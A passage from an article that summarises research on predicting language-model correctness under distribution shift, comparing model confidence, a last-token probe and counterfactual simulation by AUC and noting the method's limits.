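|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Probe on the last word of the prompt | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The probe was the best of the three on familiar prices, but it was no better than the network's confidence once the currency changed. Across five tasks, counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of ten unfamiliar settings and improved average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

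Causal features did much better here than in the sixteen prediction tasks, probably because researchers can record every variable inside a network and intervene on any of them, so they needn't rely on expert opinion about which features are causes. How they used the features also mattered. When Huang and colleagues rephrased the prompts in the task about people, an ordinary probe on the causal variable scored 0.67, below the 0.75 of a probe on unrelated activity.

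The method needs a known mechanism, and nobody has found one for most of what language models do. One test used exam questions from many subjects, which share little besides their multiple-choice format. There, the method did slightly worse than the network's confidence on familiar questions (0.79 against 0.81). The experiments mainly used one fairly small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so it is unclear how well the method would work on the much larger models now in use.
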